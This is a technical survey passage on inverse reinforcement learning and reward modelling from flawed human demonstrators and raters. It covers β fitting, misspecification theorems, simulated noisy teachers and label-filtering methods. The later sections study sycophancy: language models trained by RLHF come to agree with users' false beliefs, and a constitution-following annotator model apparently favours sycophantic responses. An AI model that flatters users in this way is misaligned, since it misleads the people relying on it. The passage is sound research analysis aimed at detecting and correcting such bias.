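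Whether a learner does worse than the prior depends partly on the score. Log loss penalises confident errors heavily. Suppose a learner gives the true reward function a probability of 90 per cent in half of all cases and 0.01 per cent in the other half. Its average log loss is 4.66, worse than the 4.16 it would get by ignoring the behaviour. Yet a helper that acted on the hypothesis the learner rated most probable would be right about half the time, compared with one time in 64 if it ignored the behaviour. Log loss is the better guide if a confident error could do serious harm, as when a helper takes an action that can't be undone.

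Learners with an approximate model of the demonstrator's flaw did much better than learners that treated it as plain noise (the Boltzmann assumption). In many cases, they did better when they knew the type of flaw but had the wrong strength, and also when they assumed the wrong kind of short-sightedness. Chan and colleagues tested the latter by pairing a learner that assumed a steep discount with a demonstrator that had a short horizon, and then swapping the two.

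This suggests that, when designing a simulated population, including roughly the right flaws matters more than getting their strengths exactly right. But each learner in these tests assumed a single flaw, so none had to decide which of several flaws a demonstrator had.

### Fitting the amount of noise

Chan and colleagues kept β at 10 whatever the demonstrator did. A designer with no model of the flaw could at least estimate how noisy the person is. Ghosal and colleagues tested this in grid worlds where the colours of the squares determined the reward, with 1,000 candidate reward functions. They gave a simulated person four known reward functions, collected five responses for each, and chose the β that fitted best. They used this β to infer an unknown reward function from five more responses. They compared this learner with one that always assumed β = 1 and one that had the true model of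 the person.

When the person really was Boltzmann-rational, the fitted β worked almost as well as the true one. The default β of 1 did much worse with very noisy people. Assuming too much rationality did more harm than assuming too little, which Ghosal and colleagues explain with three short proofs.

Suppose the person mistakenly chooses an option worth Δ less than the best one. The Boltzmann formula divides the chosen option's term by a sum that includes the best option's term, so the probability of the choice under the true reward function is at most exp(−β · Δ). With Δ = 1, this limit is 37 per cent at β = 1, 0.7 per cent at β = 5 and 0.005 per cent at β = 10. A learner that assumes a high β can nearly rule out the true reward function after one mistake.

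A second proof shows that a high β makes the learner more confident in its answer, whether or not the answer is right. At β = 0, the learner keeps its prior whatever the person does. As β approaches infinity, the learner rules out every reward function under which the chosen option was not the best.

The remaining proof is meant to show that a low β is safe if the person never errs. Its claim is that the true reward function is then a maximum-likelihood estimate (one that makes the observed choice as probable as possible) at any β, which is too strong. If the café is worth 1 more than the doughnut and the person chooses the café, the true reward function gives that choice a probability of 73 per cent at β = 1. A candidate that makes the café worth 2 more gives it 88 per cent and so fits better. A weaker claim holds and is enough to support the advice. When the person chooses the best of n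 options, the true reward function gives that choice a probability of at least 1/n, so no single correct choice can come close to ruling out the true function.

Ghosal and colleagues recommend erring towards a low β. This protects a learner against occasional slips, but it only delays the wrong conclusion when the flaw is consistent. If a learner is deciding whether someone prefers smoking by 1 or abstaining by 1, seeing them smoke ten cigarettes in a row at β = 1 raises the odds in favour of smoking to about 22,000 to 1. At β = 0.1, reaching the same odds takes a hundred cigarettes.

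When people were systematically biased, the fitted β helped if they focused on extreme moments or were short-sighted, but not if they were optimistic. Even where it helped, it often did much worse than the true model of the bias.

This is partly because the best β for a short-sighted person hardly depended on the reward function, so a value fitted on one task suited the next. For an optimist, the best β varied much more. Very strong optimism also produced behaviour that no reward function could reproduce with Boltzmann noise. But for a person with a discount of 0.1, the Boltzmann model fitted the behaviour closely under many different reward functions, so even a good fit did not identify the true one.

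The noise level also affects which questions a robot should ask. A demonstration is a choice among all possible paths, many of which reveal little about the reward, and a very noisy person is likely to pick one of those. A comparison offers only two paths, which the robot can select to be informative. In the simulations, comparisons therefore revealed more at low β, where choices are noisier, and demonstrations revealed more at high β. A robot that overestimates how well people demonstrate will ask for demonstrations when it should offer comparisons.

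The study of seven volunteers supports this. Each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five assigned reward functions. Ghosal and colleagues fitted β on four of the reward functions and inferred the fifth. Fitting improved inference from the demonstrations, which slippery controls had made difficult, but not from the comparisons, where people chose almost perfectly. The benefit was particularly large when the robot chose what to ask. However, the sample was small, and slippery controls mostly add random error, the kind of error β can represent.

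### Which mismatches do no harm

A mathematical answer to this question needs a definition of harm. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) uses two. The stricter requires the inferred reward function to rank all policies in the same order as the true one, while the looser requires only that both have the same optimal policies. The looser definition is enough for labelling mistakes, because reward functions that meet it agree on which actions are best.

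If data is unlimited and the learner can consider any reward function, a learner that assumes Boltzmann noise meets the looser standard for a large class of people. These people take every action at least occasionally and, in every state, take the best action most often. Their errors can otherwise have any pattern. The smoker is outside this class because their most frequent action is the wrong one. Tempted café-lovers are also outside it if they usually give in when they are close to the doughnuts.

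Under the stricter standard, the Boltzmann model tolerates a wrong β but no other mismatch. A learner that assumes perfect planning tolerates no mismatch under either standard.

A wrong β is harmless here because it only rescales the inferred reward, which leaves the ranking unchanged. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same point, with the condition that the rescaled reward must still be within the range the learner allows. Ghosal and colleagues found a wrong β very damaging, but they used a fixed list of candidate reward functions and five responses. The rescaled reward function may not have been on the list, and five responses are too few for the errors to average out. A network trained on a simulated population is closer to their situation, because the population also has a limited range of rewards.

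### What a known flaw leaves open

A learner that knows the flaw exactly still can't always work out what the person wants. Skalse and Abate proved this for people who discount in any way other than exponentially. Their gym example can illustrate this, with rewards of −1 for joining, −16 for exercising, 30 for the later benefit and 0 for going home. The learner knows that the person weights each reward by 1/(1 + delay).

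Adding a bonus of 15 for joining and a penalty of 30 for whatever the person does next to the reward function does not change the person's behavior, whether they are naive or sophisticated. At the start, the next step has a weight of one half, so the bonus and the penalty cancel. After joining, the penalty applies equally to exercising and going home, so it does not affect that choice.

A patient planner, who doesn't discount, would join and exercise under the original reward function but go straight home under the altered one. Joining and exercising is worth 13 under the original function and 14 − 46 + 30 = −2 under the altered one, while going straight home is worth 0 under both. If a naive person joins and then goes home, joining was right under the original function and a mistake under the altered one, and you can never tell from their behaviour in this setting which function applies.

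Skalse and Abate proved that such pairs of reward functions exist in nearly every environment where episodes have a limited length, unless the person's discount between now and the next step equals that of the patient planner. A different environment can sometimes distinguish the two reward functions. If this naive person had to choose one step earlier, the full plan would be worth 1.67 to them under the original reward function and −0.83 under the altered one, so they would set out for the gym only in the first case. A prior that assigns low probability to a penalty of 30 for leaving the reception desk would also help.

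### Small errors in the model

No model of human error will be exactly right, so a designer needs to know whether a nearly correct model gives nearly correct preferences. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, by Joey Hong, Kush Bhatia and Anca Dragan, contains one discouraging theorem and one encouraging theorem on this question.

The discouraging theorem applies when a person chooses from a continuous range of actions. The person's true policy can be arbitrarily close to the learner's model, and the squared error in the inferred reward can still be more than half the largest possible. In the paper's example, actions and the unknown reward parameter θ both lie between 0 and 1. A person with θ near 0 likes low actions, and a person with θ near 1 likes high ones. The person acts as the learner expects, except that if θ is below 0.001 they hugely overvalue a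 tiny interval around one action, say 1. The learner then observes action 1 and infers that θ is close to 1, when it is really close to 0.

The two policies are close because the interval is so narrow. If the person overweights it a billionfold but it is only a trillionth wide, they choose from it less than once in a thousand times. The theorem assumes that the learner's data consist entirely of those choices. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, since it requires a bias toward exactly the actions in the dataset.

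Their encouraging theorem needs a condition called *strong log-concavity*. As the reward parameters change, the logarithm of each action's probability must curve downwards, by at least some amount c everywhere. Let D be the average KL divergence between the person's policy and the learner's model of it, given the true reward and averaged over the states the person visits. Then

expected squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2 / c) · D

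With unlimited data, the learner picks the parameters that fit the behaviour best. These can fit better than the true parameters by at most D, because nothing predicts the person better than the person's own policy. If the true parameters are at a distance d from the best-fitting ones, the curvature means they fit worse by at least (c/2) · d², so d² is at most (2/c) · D. This argument uses the curvature condition only for the learner's own model, where a designer can check it. Hong and colleagues assume it for the person as well.

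The size of c matters a great deal. For a Boltzmann choice between two options at β = 1, c is the smallest value of p(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing the first option. If the reward gap between the options is at most 1, 2/c is about 10. If the gap can be as large as 5, p can get very close to 1 and 2/c rises to about 300.

The condition can also fail in simple settings. In a small grid that Hong and colleagues describe, going up from the centre is the best move when the reward parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. The probability of going up therefore falls and then rises as the parameter increases.

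For short-sightedness, they bound D by the difference between the person's discount γ* and the assumed discount γ:

D ≤ 2 · (number of actions) · (largest reward) · |γ − γ*| / [(1 − γ) · (1 − γ*)]

The bound shrinks in proportion to the error, but it can be very loose. With five actions, a largest reward of 3 and discounts of 0.98 and 0.97, it comes to 500. In the grid experiments, the unknown reward was between 1 and 4, so its squared error could never exceed 9, and a bound this loose is uninformative there.

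The experiments were more reassuring than the bound. In the grids, the agent could stop at a nearby waypoint worth 1 or take a more dangerous route to a goal of unknown value. Hong and colleagues made the simulated demonstrators increasingly short-sighted, or increasingly confident that their moves would succeed. The error in the inferred value grew less than proportionally with the divergence between the policies. The same happened in Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing game, where the learner had to infer the landing pad's position from demonstrators that misjudged the engines' power or had not finished learning to fly.

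Ten people also played a version of Lunar Lander. They tended to allow too little for gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a network to imitate them, then moved the learner's model step by step from near-optimal play towards this imitation. The error in the inferred position shrank smoothly as the model got closer. This was a favourable test, because every intermediate model mixed near-optimal play with the correct model of the players. A designer's guess about people's flaws may be wrong in some other direction.

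Skalse and Abate (2024) reach a much more pessimistic conclusion in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. Their measure of error ignores a reward function's scale and any part of it that cannot affect how it ranks policies. The error is 0 when two reward functions rank all policies identically and 1 when they are exact opposites.

Skalse and Abate prove in their 2024 paper that a nearly correct discount does not guarantee a nearly correct ranking. In their 2023 paper, they had presumed that it would. Suppose entering a shop brings a reward of 9,000 and leaving it a step later brings −10,000. A planner with a discount of 0.9 values this pair of rewards at zero, so a learner that assumes this discount cannot detect whether the person's reward function includes the pair. If the person's discount is really 0.91, the pair is worth −100 to them, which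 may outweigh everything else they care about. However close the two discounts are, the difference matters if the rewards are large enough. Skalse and Abate show that errors of up to 0.5 on their scale are always possible, and they prove the same for small mistakes about what actions do.

They also proved that any continuous planner, including the Boltzmann one, can produce nearly identical behaviour from opposite rankings. If the café is worth 100.01 and the doughnut 100, a person with β = 1 chooses the café 50.25 per cent of the time. Swapping the values lowers that to 49.75 per cent, so an error of half a percentage point in the observed behaviour reverses the inferred preference.

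### What divides the two results

Both sets of theorems can be true because they rest on different assumptions.

| | Hong and colleagues | Skalse and Abate |
|---|---|---|
| Possible reward functions | Only one fits the behaviour best; the experiments have one unknown number | Any reward function, in most of the results |
| Measure of error | Squared distance between reward parameters | Difference in how the rewards rank policies |
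| Condition on the planner | Strong log-concavity | Continuity, or indifference to bonus-and-penalty pairs |
| What the result covers | The average over datasets | The worst case, with unlimited data |

In the last example, the two reward functions are almost the same by squared distance but rank policies in opposite orders. If the only decision is between one café and one doughnut, the person loses 0.01 in reward when a helper chooses wrongly, so squared distance seems the more sensible measure. But Hong and colleagues acknowledge that some new environments could amplify a small difference in rewards, so they do not try to bound how well a helper would perform.

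The range of possible reward functions is probably the more important difference. When there is only one unknown, such as the position of a landing pad, the reward function can't contain a hidden bonus and penalty. Skalse and Abate object that in most real cases several reward functions fit the behaviour equally well. But they accept that restricting the candidate reward functions could remove some of their counterexamples. For instance, if a person is known to care about only one transition between states, a wrong discount no longer affects which policies are optimal.

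Training on a simulated population restricts which reward functions a network is likely to infer. If no simulated demonstrator had a reward of 9,000 for entering a shop, the network is unlikely to infer one. This restriction helps only if the designer included the real person's reward function, and nobody can check that from behaviour.

### Everyday cases

Steinhardt and Evans describe an ordinary situation with the same structure as the artificial-looking counterexamples in these proofs. Someone does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which this person enjoys boring tasks predicts their behaviour correctly on 99 days out of 100. A model that includes the goal could be right every time, but a few small errors about how the person pursues it would bring its accuracy below 99 per cent, and the model with the wrong preference would then predict better.

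Steinhardt and Evans think it plausible but not certain that a closer look would favour the correct model, because people who work towards a goal do a boring task differently from people who enjoy it. They point out that language models that ignored grammar used to predict the next word better than models built around sentence structure, although linguists expected the reverse.

In some of their other examples, the learner is mistaken about the person's situation rather than about how the person plans. If it thinks someone could have taken an action that was unavailable, it may infer that they strongly wanted to avoid that action. In another example, someone takes a drug that is widely known not to work. They may believe that it works, have picked up the wrong pill or want its side effects, and each explanation implies a different preference.

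Even deciding what counts as an action can build in an assumption. In a video, an attacker strikes a pilot and the pilot hits back by reflex. A program that labels the reflex as an ordinary action will treat it as evidence of what the pilot wants. The learner cannot correct the label from the video, because the video doesn't show the mental process behind the pilot's blow.

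## Reward models trained on flawed comparisons

Most of the demonstrators described so far walked, drove or played a game, and their flaws were in how they planned. Reward models are trained on the choices of people who judge what someone else has done, so simulations of these people need flaws in judgement. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) built a set of such simulated judges, which they call teachers, in *B-Pref*.

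A teacher watches two short clips of a simulated robot and picks the better one. The teacher's choice depends on the true reward, which a hidden function assigns to each step of a clip. The learner receives only these choices. It trains a reward model on them, then trains the robot to maximize that model's reward. The robot's score is the true reward it earns, divided by what a robot earns after training directly on the true reward.

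### Six simulated teachers

For a clip of H steps, the teacher's impression of the clip is

S = sum over steps t of γ^(H − t) · r(t)

and the teacher chooses between the two clips by the Bradley–Terry formula, with S in place of the reward.

With γ = 1, S is the total reward. The oracle always picks the higher total, and each flawed teacher differs from it in one way.

| Teacher | What it does | Setting |
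|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Picks the clip with the higher total | β → ∞, γ = 1 |
| Noisy | Picks by the formula, so close calls often go wrong | β = 1 |
| Short-sighted | Gives later steps more weight | γ = 0.9 |
| Error-prone | Picks as the oracle does, then reverses the answer with probability ε | ε = 0.1 |
| Indifferent | Declares a tie if the totals differ by less than δ | δ = a tenth of what the robot currently earns in an average clip |
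| Skipping | Gives no answer if both totals are below δ | The same δ |

Suppose one clip has rewards of 5, 0 and 0, and the other has 0, 0 and 4. The oracle picks the first clip, by 5 to 4. A short-sighted teacher with γ = 0.8 gives less weight to earlier rewards. It multiplies the 5 by 0.8² to get 3.2, which is less than 4, so it picks the second clip. The walkers in earlier examples instead ignored the distant future.

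At γ = 0.9, the first clip would still win, by 4.05 to 4. But the benchmark's clips are 25 or 50 steps long. In a 50-step clip, the first step has 0.6 per cent of the last step's weight, and the final ten steps carry about 65 per cent of the total.

Lee and colleagues tested two learning algorithms, PEBBLE and PrefPPO, on two walking robots and two robot-arm tasks, and PEBBLE did better in most of them. Both algorithms did fairly well with the oracle, indifferent and skipping teachers, and often did badly with the noisy and error-prone ones. On the four-legged robot, the indifferent and skipping teachers were more useful than the oracle, perhaps because a forced choice between two nearly equal clips exaggerates a trivial difference. Label smoothing, a standard remedy that replaces labels of 1 and 0 with 0.95 and 0.05, hardly helped with the error-prone teacher.

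Short-sightedness did less damage. In *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), PEBBLE scored 763 points on the two-legged walker with the short-sighted teacher and 877 with the oracle. On the four-legged robot and the button-pressing task, the two teachers gave almost the same results. A robot that walks well at the end of a clip was probably walking well at the beginning, so forgetting the beginning seldom reverses the teacher's preference.

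### Fitting, filtering and undoing

The noisy and error-prone teachers both give wrong answers at random, but *Residual Reward Models* (2025) points out that the noisy teacher errs mostly on close calls, as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts, while the error-prone teacher errs as often on easy comparisons as on hard ones. As a result, the error-prone teacher produces labels that no reward function can explain.

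For example, suppose clip A is better than B, and B is better than C. The error-prone teacher picks the better clip 90 per cent of the time in every pair. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, matching that rate requires a reward gap of 2.2 between A and B and the same gap between B and C. The gap between A and C is then 4.4, so the model predicts that the teacher will pick A over C 98.8 per cent of the time, when the actual rate is 90. With enough answers, the model would still rank the three clips correctly, because the majority of answers are right for every pair.

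The short-sighted teacher can cause the model to rank events in the wrong order. Suppose event X is worth 5 and event Y is worth 4. In three-step clips, X always comes first and Y always comes last. A teacher with γ = 0.8 and β = 1 then picks Y 69 per cent of the time. An ordinary reward model fitted to these answers infers that Y is worth 0.8 more than X.

A model can correct for the flaw if its own formula includes the same weights. The 69 per cent then implies only that y − 0.64x = 0.8, where x and y are the values of the two events. If the training data also includes clips in which Y comes first and X last, the teacher will pick X 92 per cent of the time, so x − 0.64y = 2.44. The two equations give x = 5 and y = 4.

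RIME filters the answers rather than modelling the flaw. It reverses answers to which the current reward model gives a probability below one in a thousand, drops those that are somewhat more probable, and trains on the rest. The threshold for dropping an answer depends on how well the model fitted the answers trusted in the previous round. If its largest loss on those was 0.1, RIME drops answers with a probability below about 9.5 per cent, apart from a tolerance that shrinks as training goes on.

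Cheng and colleagues tested the filter with the error-prone teacher at five error rates of up to 30 per cent. On average, the filter raised PEBBLE's success at pressing the button from 50 to 86 per cent and the four-legged robot's score from 209 to 416, but it made no difference on a running robot.

The filter works because neural networks tend to learn the general pattern in their data before they memorise the exceptions. If the flaw is the general pattern, as in the clips where X always comes first, the correct answers look wrong because they are the exceptions.

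Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) describe this limit in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*. They use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference labels without a separate reward model. Their method gives each label a weight between 0 (reversed) and 1 (trusted) and learns the weights along with the preferences. Reversing every label and replacing every weight w with 1 − w leaves their objective unchanged, which is another form of the sign reversal in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. They avoid the reversal by starting from an ordinary DPO fit, which trusts the labels.

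A single label may not reveal whether it has been reversed. Suppose the true reward gap between two responses is d, and the label has a 50 per cent chance of being reversed. Even someone who knows d will misjudge whether the label is reversed with a probability of at least 1 / (1 + exp(d)), which is 27 per cent for a gap of 1 and 0.7 per cent for a gap of 5.

A learner can also undo random flips if it knows how common they are. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula for a known flip rate ε, where L is the training loss:

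corrected loss = [(1 − ε) · L(label as given) − ε · L(label reversed)] / (1 − 2ε)

Averaged over the flips, the terms for the wrong label cancel, leaving the loss for the right one. When the fraction of flipped labels, ε, is 0.5, the formula divides by zero because the labels contain no information. At ε = 0.75 it works again by treating the less frequent label as correct, but only if the learner is given this error rate.

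The same guide puts most real flip rates between 5 and 20 per cent. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) reports that human labellers disagree with one another about 25 per cent of the time. These figures are roughly consistent, since two raters who each err independently on 15 per cent of pairs would disagree on 25.5 per cent of them. But raters who share a bias agree when they are both wrong, so disagreement rates don't measure how common shared biases are.

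### Errors with a pattern

A filter that works on randomly flipped labels may fail when errors depend on what the clips contain. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) simulates teachers that err more often when two clips look alike, when the robot strains its joints much more in one clip than in the other, or when the current reward model's prediction of which clip is better is most uncertain. In some of these settings the filtering method RIME did much worse than with random flips, and in most of them methods with no filter did better than RIME.

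Errors that follow a pattern can be harder to catch than random ones, as with the teacher that errs where the reward model is uncertain. A filter looks for answers the model rated as unlikely, and when the model is uncertain, it rates neither answer that way. But patterned errors were not always harder to catch. On the two-legged walker, RIME handled errors caused by strained joints better than random ones.

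B-Pref's list of flaws is still in use. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) adapts all five to judgements of single clips and combines them in one simulated teacher, with their strengths set by hand at two levels of severity. It does not simulate a population of teachers with different flaws.

### Scripted teachers and people

*Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park et al., 2023) compares a scripted "oracle" teacher with human teachers, who were the researchers themselves. The two kinds of teacher disagreed often on every task. In one pair of clips, the first shows an ant-like robot flipped onto its back close to the goal, and the second shows the robot farther away but on its feet. The scripted teacher prefers the first clip because its reward function measures only distance to the goal. The human teacher prefers the second because the robot in the first is stuck.

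The benchmark defines the script's reward function as the truth, so by that definition the human has made a mistake here, even though the script left something out. A high rate of disagreement between people and a scripted teacher therefore doesn't measure human error.

The choice of teacher also changed which reward model looked best. The table gives average scores over four maze tasks and four walking or hopping tasks, where 100 is expert performance.

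| Reward model | Mazes, scripted | Mazes, human | Walking, scripted | Walking, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard: scores each step separately | 26 | 20 | 80 | 62 |
| With memory of earlier steps | 39 | 24 | 86 | 71 |
| Preference Transformer | 50 | 49 | 80 | 84 |

The model with memory scores highest on the walking tasks with scripted answers, but with human answers it falls 13 points behind the Preference Transformer. That network also has memory, but it learns how much weight the judge gives to each moment of a clip. Once the network is trained, the robot learns from its step rewards and not from the weights. The method therefore treats an emphasis on striking moments as part of how people judge rather than what they want.

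Cheng and colleagues also used five students with no background in robotics as judges. The students saw clips of a hopping robot and knew only that it should learn to do backflips. Their answers differed from those of an expert-written reward function almost 40 per cent of the time. With 100 of these answers, RIME still taught the robot to do consecutive backflips and did much better than PEBBLE. This is encouraging evidence for filtering, but it comes from one task, and nobody knows how many of the disagreements were mistakes. Cheng and colleagues call for simulated errors that are closer to human ones.

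### Lowering β for suspect choices

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, by Tiffany Horter, Andrew Markham, Niki Trigoni and Serena Booth, tests what happens when most labels are wrong in a consistent way. Its main dataset contains about 29,000 multiple-choice questions designed to provoke 29 cognitive biases, such as anchoring. Each question has a correct answer and an answer that someone with the bias would give.

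Horter and colleagues simulated the raters by copying each question several times. At a 3:1 ratio, they marked the biased answer as preferred in three copies and the correct answer as preferred in one. They trained a reward model on these labels, then used it to train a language model, Mistral-7B, to answer new questions of the same kinds.

A reward model with a fixed β learns the bias. If the data contains three biased labels for every correct one, the model fits them by scoring the biased answer higher by ln(3) / β, or 1.1 at β = 1. Lowering β widens this gap, as with the daily smoker. Fitting one β to a whole type of feedback, as Ghosal and colleagues did, cannot reverse it.

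Horter and colleagues therefore gave each label its own β. A second language model acts as a judge and estimates the probability D that the chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias. The label's coefficient is then

β = 1 / [1 + exp(−k · (θ − D))]

with k = 30 and θ = 0.4 for the main dataset. If the judge puts D at 0.2, β is 0.998 and the label counts almost fully. At D = 0.4 it is 0.5, and at D = 0.6 it is only 0.002.

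If the judge gives the three biased choices a D of 0.6 and the correct one a D of 0.2, the best fit puts the correct answer about 5.6 ahead. The three biased labels have so little weight in the fit that the single correct label outweighs them.

The table shows how often the trained language model gave the correct answer. Before any of this training, it was right 42.4 per cent of the time.

| Biased to correct labels | Fixed β = 1 | β set by the judge |
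|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3:1 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5:1 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

With β fixed and three incorrect labels for every correct one, fewer than one in fifty of the language model's answers were correct. The model learns to give whichever answer scores higher, so it almost always gives the answer that most labels favor. The results were about the same with β fixed at 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9, or chosen at random for each question.

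This experiment is one of the few that vary the share of flawed choices and measure the effect on a trained model. It varies the overall rate of bias but not how common each bias is relative to the others.

A further test on a smaller set of 205 questions shows that the judge has to assess the answer and not just the question. When β depended on the chosen answer, 54.6 per cent of answers were correct. When β depended only on how likely the question was to provoke a bias, 9.4 per cent were correct, about the same as with a fixed β. Lowering β for a whole question discounts its correct and biased labels equally, so the more common label still prevails.

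The method works only if some raters chose correctly, because it can give a biased label less weight but cannot reverse it. In these datasets, every question had at least one correct label. If a bias had led all the raters to choose wrongly, the biased answer would still score higher, however small β was.

### The judge's list of flaws

The judge identified the more biased answer in 82 per cent of unseen pairs, but its accuracy varied widely between biases. For the 21 biases it recognised more than 85 per cent of the time, the share of correct answers was over 80 percentage points higher than with a fixed β. For the four it recognised less than 55 per cent of the time, the share was at most one point higher.

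The reward model discounts only the preferences that the judge classifies as biases. If raters are equally wrong about two kinds of question but the judge identifies only one of the errors as a bias, the model will correct for that error and learn the other as a preference.

Horter and colleagues checked the judge on 20 labelled examples of each bias and inverted its scores for any bias that it consistently got backwards. They also chose k and θ by how well the results separated correct preferences from biased ones. Checking the judge took 580 examples across the 29 biases, and each requires someone to know which bias is involved and which answer is correct, so a rater's flaw that nobody has listed would not be checked this way.

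Horter and colleagues also tested how much error the method tolerates by adding noise to the judge's scores. The changes in β helped more than they harmed even when the judge's accuracy fell to 57 per cent. But they only recalculated β and did not retrain the models, so the results for individual biases are better evidence of what a weak judge achieves. Those results were no worse than with a fixed β, although at 3:1 the fixed-β results left almost no room to do worse.

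### How a liking for agreement enters the reward

Outside such constructed datasets, the best-studied effect of rater bias is *sycophancy*, a language model's tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when raters' choices will produce it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model with a reward model built from human choices.

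For a prompt that contains a false belief, they divide the possible responses into those that agree with it and those that correct it. Only comparisons between an agreeing and a correcting response can tell the reward model which kind to favour. Their measure of bias is

B = the average, over such pairs, of ln[P(agreeing response wins) / P(correcting response wins)]

If the Bradley–Terry formula can describe the raters exactly, each logarithm equals the reward gap for its pair. B is then the average reward of agreeing responses minus that of correcting ones, so the reward model gives agreeing responses the higher average reward if and only if B is positive.

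B can be negative even when raters prefer agreement in most comparisons. Suppose raters compare one agreeing response with ten corrections. They prefer the agreeing response 60 per cent of the time against each of nine corrections, but only 1 per cent of the time against the tenth, which is excellent. The nine pairs contribute 0.41 each and the tenth contributes −4.6, so B is about −0.09 and the reward model favours correction on average.

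When the formula only approximates the raters, B must exceed a margin before the conclusion holds. If all choice probabilities lie between 10 and 90 per cent and the formula is off by 2 percentage points on average, the margin is 0.02 / (0.1 × 0.9), or 0.22. This corresponds to raters preferring the agreeing response about 56 per cent of the time.

Training then amplifies the gap. In the idealised version that Shapira and colleagues analyse, training multiplies the probability of each response by exp(strength · reward), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If a language model agrees with a false belief half the time and every agreeing response has a reward 1 higher than every correction, training at a strength of 2 raises the rate of agreement to 88 per cent.

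Shapira and colleagues checked public reward models for this gap. They added a user's wrong suggestion to each question, then generated 64 responses that agreed with the suggestion and 64 that corrected it. For 30 to 40 per cent of the questions, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. Picking the highest-scoring of several responses made sycophancy more common on those questions as the number of responses grew, and rarer on the others.

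These results come from real reward models, but they don't show what was wrong with the raters. Shapira and colleagues suggest that a rater may like responses that support the user, or may share the user's false belief and pick what seems true. Both kinds of rater produce the same labels. Shapira and colleagues also conjecture, but have not tested, that sycophancy will be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the responses, since that person is sure to share the belief.

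They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a response agrees with a false belief. They prove that the right penalty stops training from increasing sycophancy while changing the model's other behaviour as little as possible. Like Horter and colleagues' judge, this method requires a detector for a flaw someone has already identified.

### Annotators with a tilted reward

Some newer tests simulate annotators that consistently apply the wrong standard. In *ABC-Align* (2026), an option's true reward is a weighted sum of 20 features. The biased annotator's weights are the true weights plus μ times a random direction. If the added vector is as long as the true weight vector and at right angles to it, an annotator that always picks the option it scores higher will pick the worse option in about a quarter of comparisons.

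An error-prone teacher that reversed 25 per cent of its answers at random would produce the same share of wrong labels, but its labels would contradict one another, and a filter could detect the contradictions. The tilted annotator's labels are perfectly consistent because a single reward function explains all of them, though it is not the true one.

Detecting the tilt requires information from outside these labels. *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (2026) uses human choices to correct a larger set of synthetic ones when training an image generator. One of its simulated annotators consistently favours animated images over photorealistic ones. The corrected method scored higher than ordinary DPO at every level of error shown, and this kind of bias produced one of the largest gaps. The correction treats the human choices as the truth, so it would not remove any bias in those choices.

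A language model used as an annotator can also have a bias that nobody designed. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fits a reward model to the choices of Gemma, a language model that was following a written constitution for AI behaviour. This reward model is a weighted sum of scores for named behaviours, so its weights are easy to read. The constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, but the weight on sycophancy was positive. The paper therefore fits a second version in which undesirable behaviours cannot have positive weights. This constraint works only for behaviours that someone has listed and marked as undesirable.

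## Matching the simulated population to real people

A designer who has listed the flaws still has to decide how common to make each one. Psychologists have catalogued more than 200 cognitive biases, according to *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents* (Pilli and Nallur, 2026). But a standard experiment on a bias doesn't measure what share of people have it.

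The test for status quo bias, the tendency to stay with the current option, asks participants to choose between teaching jobs at two colleges. One group hears that they already work at College A, another that they work at College B, and a third that they have no job yet. Each person sees only one version. If half the people with no job pick College A, and 60 per cent of those told they work there do, it could be that one person in five always stays put and the rest split evenly, or that everyone leans slightly towards staying. The experiment would give the same result either way, but the two populations would have to be simulated very differently.

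The results may not carry over to new situations either. Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, say this research has produced a long list of errors people make in specific situations, with little guidance on which error will dominate in a new one. They see more promise in *resource rationality*, the theory that people do as well as they can given limited time, memory and computing power. A designer could simulate those limits and let the errors follow from them, as Jacob and colleagues did with their inference budgets. Someone would still have to measure how the limits vary between people.

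The estimated size of one flaw also depends on which other flaws the model includes. *Optimal Defaults with Normative Ambiguity* (Goldin and Reck, 2020) describes two studies, from a literature mostly about health insurance, that found people behaving as if switching plans cost them thousands of dollars. When the studies accounted for inattention, the apparent cost fell to hundreds of dollars.

### People working for a known reward

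Another approach is to pay people to pursue a reward, then fit the share of simulated demonstrators with each flaw to the ways people's choices depart from maximizing that reward. Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*, collected more than 240,000 choices on 13,006 pairs of gambles, the largest dataset of this kind at the time. Participants received $0.75 plus a tenth of one reward drawn at random from those they had won.

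The rewards shown on screen didn't always match the bonuses participants received. If the randomly drawn reward was negative, the bonus was zero, so participants couldn't lose money. Suppose one option is a sure 1 and the other wins or loses 10 with equal chances. The sure option has the higher average reward on screen, 1 compared with 0, but its average bonus is only $0.10, compared with $0.50 for the gamble. A designer who treated the displayed numbers as the true reward would record the better-paid choice as a mistake.

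Ho and Griffiths report that a mixture of classic theories of choice predicted data like these as well as an unrestricted neural network, and reached high accuracy much faster. So fitting a mixture is feasible, but estimating how common a rare flaw is takes many participants. In the earlier restaurant example with only rational and tempted demonstrators, the learner's conclusion changed when about 5 per cent were tempted. If 10 of 200 participants show the flaw, the true share could easily be from 2 to 8 per cent. The probability that the walker prefers the café is 39 per cent if the share is 2 per cent, and 58 per cent if it is 8 per cent.

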